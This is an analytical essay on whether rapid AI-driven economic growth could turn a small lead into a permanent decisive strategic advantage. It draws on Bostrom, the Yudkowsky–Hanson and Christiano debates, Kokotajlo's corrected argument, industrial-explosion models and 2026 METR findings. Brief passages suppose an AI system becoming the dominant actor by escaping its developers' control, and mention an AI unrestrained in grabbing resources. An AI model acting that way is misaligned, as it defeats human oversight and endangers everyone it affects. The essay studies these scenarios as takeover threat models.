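# Could rapid AI-driven growth turn a small lead into a permanent one?

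## What does it mean for one actor to gain a permanent lead?

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued for two decades about whether advanced AI could put one country, company or machine so far ahead that nobody else could catch up. The debate concerns a future period in which AI does most of the work people do now and economies grow many times faster than they ever have.

Suppose two powers have economies of about the same size just before rapid AI-driven growth begins, and one is a few months ahead in AI. At today's pace of growth, a few months hardly matter because neither economy changes much in that time. Once both start growing at unprecedented speed, the leader could change a great deal before the follower reaches the leader's starting point. The gap might still close, since the follower can buy, copy or steal what the leader had to invent. It might also widen until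 the follower can't refuse any of the leader's demands, and then remain that wide.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the phrase *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor holds one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A state that could disarm every rival overnight without suffering serious retaliation would qualify.

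The political outcome that might follow is a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) that no other entity could thwart. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach.

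Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that under a singleton, many people's wishes could jointly shape the future, or a narrow group could capture it. Any singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

A *multipolar* world has several powers that can check one another, as the states of seventeenth-century Europe did. A *unipolar* world has one power that nobody can check, such as a state with the only army. *Lock-in* means a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse. For example, if one power owned nearly all the sunlight in the solar system, its rivals could stay small even if they learned everything it knew.

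There are two ways to measure a lead. A *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now, for instance six months. A *size lead* is the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's at a given moment, for instance two to one. If two countries follow the same growth path, the same time lead produces a larger size lead when growth is faster. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every thirty years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that pace, a one-year time lead makes the leader's output about 2 per cent larger than the follower's. If output doubled every month, a six-month time lead would make the leader's output sixty-four times the follower's. So if growth speeds up, a follower can halve its delay and still fall much further behind in output.

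### Growing, dominating, lasting

"AI will give someone a permanent lead" combines three claims: that the lead grows, that it becomes large enough for the leader to dominate, and that it lasts. Each can be true without the others.

If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, as in an example from Forethought, and both grow at the same steady rate, the ratio stays at eight to one indefinitely. This lead lasts, but it doesn't grow or give the United States control over Britain. A lead can also grow without producing dominance. If one power's share of world output rose from 52 to 65 per cent, its lead would grow, but rivals with nuclear weapons and a third of world output could still refuse its demands.

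The early Cold War is the usual example of an advantage that may have been overwhelming but did not last. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats the late 1940s to the mid-1950s as a close analogue of such an advantage. Only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, but its advantage was gone within about a decade. Both sides knew it would be short-lived, because the Soviet programme was under way with help from spies. It is also doubtful that the small early arsenal could have subdued the Soviet Union, which had already survived the losses of 1941 and 1942.

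In 2005, Bostrom gave two reasons why a technological lead, such as one in AI, could become permanent. An agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter for its own security. And once a singleton existed, it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it suppress challengers from within. Both reasons are conditional, and he noted that wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder.

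Permanence matters because a world of many states has protections when one of them goes wrong. Competitors can overtake it, neighbours can intervene, its people can emigrate, foreign ideas can filter in, and better-run societies can give its reformers a model. Bostrom observed that none of these protections would operate in a bad singleton. He still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

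### Ability, will and the kinds of actor

An actor can have a decisive advantage and not use it. American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes President Eisenhower on the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

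The essay concludes that an actor should count as having a decisive advantage only if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. By this definition, a bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity might count as decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This is a sensible way to rank threats, but Bostrom's narrower usage works better for the question of permanence, because a government that would never exploit its lead may be succeeded by one that would.

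An AI system might be less restrained than a person. People are wary of betting everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many such restraints on humans don't apply to artificial systems. A machine that valued every additional unit of resources equally would take that bet at anything better than even odds. But this argument depends on what the machine values, and a system with cautious goals would hold back as people do.

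In most of this literature, the actor is a country, usually the United States or China, though it could also be a bloc. No country produces more than half of world output alone, but the United States and its allies together already do, as Forethought notes. A bloc might also form by treaty. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes an imagined international AI laboratory, with strong punishments for defectors, whose collective leadership would hold the advantage. A company is less likely to be the actor, since it would have to acquire an enormous amount of physical capital before its own government intervened. An AI system could become the actor by escaping its developers' control.

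Whatever the actor is, it must be able to act as a single unit. Katja Grace (2014) applies this to AI in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject. All the copies of a program might together outperform humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies. She adds that this is what usually happens when a technology develops.

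Bostrom doubts that many AI systems of similar strength would restrain one another, though some people find that idea reassuring. Systems built from the same template might all have the same flaw, and competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

### From a single project to whole economies

The oldest version of this worry starts from the *intelligence explosion*, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until humans were far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, forecast that this would happen with one machine in one place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom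 Debate* reports that he debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

Bostrom's book applied the forecast to competition between AI projects. According to Katja Grace's summary, leading technical projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the *takeoff*, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, takes only weeks, the leader finishes before the runner-up has begun. Even if their takeoffs overlap, a runner-up that started just behind may be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress accelerates.

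Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". He argued that being intelligent means being good at a great many separate mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts, so a small team would have to out-invent the rest of the world on thousands of parts at once. He also said that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice of overall architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. That experience had ended about twenty years before he cited it in 2014, well before the methods behind today's systems, so it counts for less than the argument about parts.

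By 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over as the main defender of gradual progress, a change that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* dates to his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, though doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI would come first and would already be transforming the world. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but almost none of the human effect on the planet. Christiano countered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas engineers will build each AI to be as useful as they can make it.

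Christiano also estimated, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide, that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. Small groups normally sell or lease a new technology, because it is worth more when more people use it, and larger groups then overtake them. His disagreement with Bostrom was largely about speed, since he agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

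Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that progress need not be sudden for one project to win. He accepts Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the original speed. He claims that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At the higher speeds, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years.

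He thinks a project could get that far ahead without discovering more than all its rivals combined. Each project can use everything the others publish plus its own unpublished discoveries, so the one with the most unpublished discoveries stays ahead of each individual rival. He puts the chance at 30 per cent or more that one AI project gains the ability to dominate.

The claim about past conquests is a guess by a writer who says he is not a historian, and he also overestimates the lead in his scenario. The leader's margin there narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was in that era, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The margin reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

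All of this was about a project that might overpower everyone else, and the discussion stayed focused on military power for some time. In *Situational Awareness*, his widely read 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He wrote in one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

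In 2025 and 2026, attention turned to ways to gain a permanent lead without aggression. Forethought asked whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, and RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) modelled when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. In these accounts the actor is a whole economy. This answers part of Christiano's objection, because a large country starts with far more than a billion dollars. An economy is also far harder to keep secret or to steer than a laboratory.

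The economic route depends on a different feedback loop, the *industrial explosion*. Today a country that builds more factories eventually runs short of people to staff them, and people take two decades to raise. If it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do, and robots for the manual work, it could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend the same way. An intelligence explosion could happen largely in software, on existing computers. An industrial explosion would probably start more slowly because it requires digging ore, smelting metal and building machines, but it would turn good designs into power stations and rockets. Forethought finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks. It acknowledges that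 most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

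## How fast could AI make an economy grow?

Economists usually model output as depending on workers, technology and capital (machines, factories and buildings). People consume most of the output and invest the rest in new capital. Extra capital is of limited use today because someone has to operate it. In a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26 per cent, while doubling both doubles output.

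An industrial explosion would remove that limit, because robots run by AI would staff the new factories. Output would then double each time the stock of machines doubled. If technology did not improve, such an economy would grow exponentially, at the same percentage rate each year.

Research could make the growth superexponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Some AI systems would work on better designs, and a larger economy could run more of these systems. For example, if each doubling of the economy pays for enough research to make every machine 20 per cent more productive, and the first doubling takes 12 months, then the second takes 10 months and the tenth takes just over two. This can happen even if each improvement takes far more research than the one before, provided the economy grows fast enough to fund it. If this pattern continued, output would become infinite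 within six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration first. The calculation doesn't show at what point that would happen.

### Why growth today is roughly exponential

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains earlier growth with a similar loop, but with people instead of AI systems. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, but only a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent.

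The loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as output rose. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. Over 80 years the number of researchers grew exponentially, yet income growth didn't speed up, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. If the number of researchers now grows more slowly, income growth should slow too, and Davidson considers stagnation this century quite plausible.

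Robin Hanson sees the same history as a series of jumps, rather than the fairly smooth acceleration Davidson sees. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he says the economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each transition took less time than the older economy took to double. That makes another jump easier to imagine, though a handful of past jumps is very little to extrapolate from.

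### Davidson's forecast and Jones's objections

Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times today's rate. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". Besides the population loop, his case drew on models that economists had built to explain the steady growth of the past century. When he changed one assumption, letting capital replace labour, most of these models produced explosive growth.

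Few economists expected such rapid growth. In the most recent long-run survey Davidson could find, every expert saw a 90 per cent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average to 2100. He gave the survey limited weight because it supplied the experts with only twentieth-century data and didn't mention AI.

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones called 30 per cent annual growth very unlikely. He estimated that it would make people about 1,000 times richer in 25 years (the correct figure is about 700). American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so the world would have to repeat all the material progress in history several times over within a generation.

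Jones also objected to the historical argument. Growth has risen by about three percentage points, and he thinks the record shows nothing more. Whether that is a tenfold rise depends on the ancient growth rate used as the starting point, and if that rate was near zero, the same method could justify any forecast. Davidson accepted much of this in his reply, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 per cent growth.

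Davidson then suggested that a hundredfold increase would be possible without new inventions if everyone consumed as much as people who now spend a million dollars a year. He thought this wouldn't need much new infrastructure. That's hard to accept, because those people live in large houses and travel a lot, and providing the same for eight billion others would take a great deal of construction. His claim is more plausible for expert services such as medical advice, because one good AI doctor can be copied as many times as there are computers to run it.

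Jones's main objection is based on Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so overall growth comes to depend on whatever people still do slowly. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet farming's share of American GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent. The cost of computing improved by more than 30 per cent a year for decades, and economic growth did not accelerate.

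The history of computing is good evidence that one spectacular technology need not change the growth rate. But computers never replaced most workers, and Jones grants that AI could in theory change the growth rate if it automated everything. Much of the dispute is therefore about how close AI will come to automating everything.

### How quickly factories could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimated the speed of the physical loop from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Binder used John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such a system could expand by feeding its output back into itself, and found that American production as it was in 2017, with robots in place of workers, would double its output roughly every year.

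Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. A robot economy could put nearly all its output into expansion. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. Construction delays would also lengthen the one-year doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly matter, because they make up a small fraction of total output.

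Binder measures physical output rather than GDP, which avoids distortion from falling prices. If robots made a hundred times as much steel, its price would collapse and GDP might rise only modestly, but there would still be a hundred times as much steel to build with. Physical output is also the better measure for a contest between powers. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

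With 2017 production methods, an economy could double in one year at the fastest, and only if every industry expanded in exactly the right proportion. Real investment booms are less balanced, but factories designed around robots should be more productive than factories designed around people. Forethought's doubling times of weeks are much more speculative because they assume technology near its physical limits.

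The first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

That would be a sharp break from the current trend. Robot production doubles about every three years on average, according to *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some thirty times present output. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit as demand grows. Many of Binder's robots would be mechanical arms and self-driving excavators rather than humanoids, but the parts industry would still have to expand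 enormously.

### What could slow it down

Jones doubts that AI can automate every task, and he doubts that extra machines would help with many of the tasks it does automate. Self-driving cars need no drivers, for example, but putting more of them on the road doesn't get anyone across town sooner. Binder replies that a few missing tasks would limit growth only later. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

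By the same arithmetic, output could only double if humans must do half of the tasks. Nobody knows what share humans will have to do. It is probably smaller in mining and manufacturing than in restaurants and hospitals, and Binder's machine economy can grow without services such as restaurants.

Energy is already a constraint. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He estimates that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one. Even with this slowdown, it would grow by about 40 per cent a year.

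Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow overall growth. He expects only oil to run seriously short, and only once the economy has grown severalfold. But a small share of costs can be misleading, because a cheap part with no substitute can halt a production line, as in the gearbox example. The time it takes to make more of such a part then matters more than its share of costs.

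Jones also expects opposition from people who would lose out. Going from the horse to the aeroplane made stables and coach drivers redundant, and a thousandfold rise in productivity would do the same to today's airports and pilots. Airport owners and workers, including pilots, would try to block it. Most of the world's people live in countries that haven't managed to deploy existing technology, often because of how those countries are run.

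Binder accepts that regulation will slow things down, but he thinks a permanent halt is unlikely because any country that permitted the robots would soon be far richer than those that didn't. This is a good argument about the world as a whole, but a weaker one about any particular country. A country that permitted the robots would also still need access to the AI systems and the machinery.

The difficulty of finding new ideas is a problem for superexponential growth in particular. Jones adds that science needs experiments, and an AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build it. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so even if research stalled completely, a robot economy could keep doubling every year or two, but the doubling time would stop shrinking.

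### AI research in late 2026

A feedback loop should appear first in research on AI itself, because software needs no new factories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put it at around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the original tasks at four months and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

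AI progress is less impressive where answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Choosing what to research is more like designing an evaluation than solving an assigned problem, so time horizons may overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

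METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate from benchmarks as 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times with all developers' models included. Faster progress can have causes other than AI, and METR's guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports that guess.

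Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Some economists hold that extra research labour achieves little without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the strictest version of that view. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks the matter "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

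Google DeepMind also credits AI with part of its recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The newspaper describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls well short of the unaided self-redesign that the term can suggest.

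Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research very soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Forecasters who were too cautious may be right to revise their predictions, but Todd's dates depend on one company's figures continuing their current trend.

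### The American economy in late 2026

None of this has yet had much effect on GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the US economy would have done without the data-centre boom. By this estimate, building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Above-trend spending on them had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brings the total effect to about 0.6 per cent.

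These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, but the feedback loop depends on what AI produces. Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gains, and he calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve also find small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably began with causes older than generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

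Jones would expect such results until automation is nearly complete. Binder would also expect them at this stage, because his doubling times apply only once AI can do essentially all human work and robots are plentiful. He doesn't think current systems are close to that, and his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

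## When does faster growth widen a small lead?

The ratio between two economies changes only if one grows by a higher percentage than the other, so fast growth doesn't by itself widen the relative gap between them. Size could cause a difference in growth rates by making a bigger economy grow faster or more slowly than a smaller one.

A single equation covers all the cases. Let Y be the size of an economy, and suppose that

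dY/dt = kYⁿ

Here dY/dt is the amount the economy adds each year, k is a constant for how efficiently it turns its size into growth, and n is an exponent for how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, kYⁿ⁻¹. If two rivals have the same k, the outcome depends on whether n is below, equal to or above 1.

If n is below 1, the growth rate falls as an economy gets bigger, so the smaller rival grows faster and the ratio shrinks towards one to one. A country's capital stock grows this way when its workforce and technology stay fixed. Where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, output rises only with the cube root of capital, which makes n one third if we ignore wear and tear. Suppose one country has 60 units of capital, growing at first by 3 per cent a year, and another has 40. After 30 years they would have about 121 and 95. The larger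 country's share would fall from 60 to 56 per cent over that time, and to 53 per cent after a century.

If n equals 1, the growth rate is k at every size and the ratio never changes. An economy in which robots staff the factories but technology does not improve would grow like this.

If n is above 1, the larger rival grows faster, which makes it larger still. Research funded by growing output can produce this effect. In *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), the economist Paul Romer built a model in which knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates. In that model, growth can speed up over time, small disturbances can grow into large ones, and large countries may always grow faster than small ones.

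### Sixty against forty

Forethought illustrates the superexponential case with n equal to 2, which means that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If an economy starts at size Y₀, its size after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If two closed economies, which exchange neither goods nor ideas, start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005 for both, the leader initially grows at 3 per cent a year and the follower at 2 per cent.

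| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Little seems to change for the first 20 years. The leader's first doubling takes almost 17 years, its second about eight and its third about four. By year 30 it is growing at 30 per cent a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The follower's share is falling rapidly, even though it is growing at 5 per cent a year, faster than it ever has.

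Forethought estimates that output would have to double every couple of years before this process could give one country the vast majority of world output. The example is consistent with that estimate, since the leader's output takes 20 months to double again once its share reaches 86 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the exponent, and 2 is a high one. If each doubling of an economy raised its growth rate by only 20 per cent, n would be about 1.26. The leader's share would still rise, but the leader would have to grow nearly 600-fold to reach 86 per cent, compared with tenfold when n is 2. Superexponential growth would therefore make a 60–40 split overwhelming only if it accelerated strongly or continued until the economies were vastly larger.

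### Converting a time lead into a size lead

At the start, the follower needs about 17 years to grow from 40 to 60. The leader reaches 600 in year 30, and the follower reaches it in year 47, again about 17 years later. So the time lead stays the same, even as the leader goes from 1.5 times the follower's size to more than 50 times.

This is because both economies follow the same path, and the follower passes each point on it about 17 years after the leader. The time lead would also be constant for any other value of n. With the same starting sizes and initial growth rate for the leader, it would stay at about 12 years if n were one third, and at about 14 years if growth were exponential. The cases differ in how much the leader grows during that interval.

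That gives a simple rule for two rivals on the same path:

size ratio = 2^(time lead ÷ doubling time)

If output doubles every year, a six-month lead equals half a doubling, so the leader is 1.4 times as large as the follower. If output doubles every month, the same lead equals six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as large. When the doubling time changes, the ratio depends on how many times the leader has doubled over the most recent period equal in length to its lead. In the example, the leader grew from 100 to 600 in the 17 years before year 30, so it was six times as large as the follower in that year.

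By the same rule, a leader has to be 3.3 doublings ahead to be ten times as large as its rival. At the recent pace of one doubling every 30 years, that would require a lead of about a century. The required lead would fall to three years and four months if output doubled yearly, and to just over three months if it doubled monthly.

### Where the formula breaks down

In the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite after 33 years and four months, when the denominator reaches zero, and the follower's becomes infinite after 50 years. Real economies have finite energy and materials, and their factories take time to build. Twelve days before the leader's output became infinite, its economy would have to double in six days. The formula can therefore describe only a period of accelerating growth, which must end before the leader's output becomes infinite.

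How the lead changes after growth stops accelerating depends on the kind of limit growth has reached. Suppose that construction times prevent any economy from doubling in less than a year. The leader would reach that pace about 17 years before the follower and keep doubling every year. By the time the follower reached it, the leader's economy would be some 100,000 times as large, and that ratio would hold for as long as both economies kept doubling yearly.

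Now suppose instead that neither economy can grow beyond 6,000, perhaps because technology can't improve any further. The leader reaches that limit in year 33, when the follower is still at 118. The follower's growth keeps accelerating, though, and it catches up a few months before year 50. A limit on size therefore removes the enormous lead that a limit on growth rate would preserve.

In a real economy, construction times would probably slow growth first, and a shortage of resources would stop it later. Forethought accepts that a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and that others would then catch up, unless the leader had already taken resources they would need. Superexponential growth can therefore make a lead overwhelming for a time without making it permanent.

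### The same equation in the chemistry of early life

Researchers who study the origin of life have for decades applied this equation to replicators, which are molecules that can copy themselves. Schuster writes it in the same form in *The mathematics of Darwin's theory of evolution*, and his solution for n = 2 matches Forethought's formula. The theory shows when a newcomer can displace an established type.

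Some replicators slow down as they become more common, because their strands stick together and can't replicate while stuck. Meszéna and Szathmáry credit the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski with first observing this kind of growth, in 1986. The sticking makes n less than 1, which allows several types to coexist. If n equals 1, the fastest copier displaces all the others until an even faster one appears.

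Replicators that make an enzyme to help copy their own kind can have an exponent n of 2, because a larger population makes more enzyme and each member then replicates faster. Karev and Koonin (2013) repeat the standard labels for the outcomes in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*: "survival of everybody" when n is below 1, "survival of the fittest" when n is 1, and "survival of the common" when n is above 1.

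Under survival of the common, a better type can lose just because it is rare. Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, give the exact condition for two enzyme-making types in a well-mixed population. A type with 40 per cent of the population wins only if it is more than 1.5 times as efficient as its rival. With 10 per cent it must be more than nine times as efficient, and with 1 per cent more than 99 times. Schuster calls this "once-for-ever selection" because a new type is extremely unlikely to replace the established one, even if it is substantially better. *Hypercycle*, an overview of the theory, uses the same effect to explain why life has a single genetic code, though nobody can observe the events that produced it.

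The condition also applies to the two closed economies. At the start, the follower would overtake the leader if its k were more than 1.5 times the leader's, for example because it put more of its output into research and new factories. By year 30 its k would have to be more than six times the leader's, and by year 33 more than 51 times. A follower could therefore win a superexponential race by adopting better policies early, but adopting the same policies a few years before the end would achieve little.

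The comparison is limited because the molecules in these models compete for a fixed amount of space, and one type can grow only by crowding out another. Several economies can grow at once, so a follower whose share falls to 2 per cent may still be richer than before.

The result also depends on thorough mixing. In *Spatial Dynamics and the Evolution of Enzyme Production* (2003), Rosas and Fontanari credit the "once-forever" finding to Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster's 1978 work and show how it can fail. They simulated replicators on a 200-by-200 grid where only close neighbours could help each other. A small colony of slightly better newcomers still couldn't take over, but a colony of much better ones often did. Members of a colony have one another as neighbours, so it matters less that their type is rare elsewhere.

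All these cases also assume that the rivals have the same exponent. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) modelled a mixture in which one type grew exponentially and the rest had self-limiting growth. Every increase in the total concentration went to the exponential type, while the concentrations of the others stayed the same. At high total concentrations, the exponential type could dominate even if it copied itself more slowly than the others.

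The economic equivalent would be a country that had automated its labour while its rivals still depended on a fixed number of workers. Its capital would grow exponentially and theirs would not, so it could overtake them even if it started smaller. An economy's initial size would therefore matter less than how soon it automated. But the advantage would last only until the others automated too, because they would then all have the same exponent again.

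### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

So far, each rival has relied only on its own output and ideas. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument was about AI projects that also learn from each other. He thought that in a sped-up Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be as decisive as a 30-year lead at the original speed.

The conversion rule shows that his argument relies on the leader having weapons a generation better than anyone else's, rather than on greater production. If industrial economies double every 15 years, as Hanson estimates, a 30-year lead is two doublings, which would make the leader only four times as large as the follower. That is a big margin, but it would hardly allow one actor to dominate the world by volume of production alone.

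In his model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, counting both its own hoard and public ideas. The project with the largest hoard adds to it fastest, so its lead grows.

Kokotajlo also gave reasons to think that a project could keep its secrets long enough. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research sped up enormously, because the people, companies and computer networks involved would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries at once, since investors already fund AI companies that go years without a profit.

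He withdrew the central step of his argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time, and a lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time shrinks.

He explains the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same thing happens to the two closed economies, and to projects if every one of them hoards all its ideas.

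Now suppose the leading project makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars at once. If the cars are 30 metres apart and travelling at 10 metres a second, the second car is three seconds behind. If the wind then brings both up to 30 metres a second at the same moment, they are still 30 metres apart, but the second car is only one second behind.

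The same thing happens with ideas. In a field that produces ten new ideas a year, a project with 30 hoarded ideas is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the project less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

Faster progress also shortens the lead that a project needs, but it shortens the project's own lead by the same factor, so the project gets no closer to having enough. If a project is three years ahead and needs to be 30 years ahead, then when everything moves ten times faster, it needs a lead of only three years, but its own lead shrinks to 0.3 years, which is still a tenth of what it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

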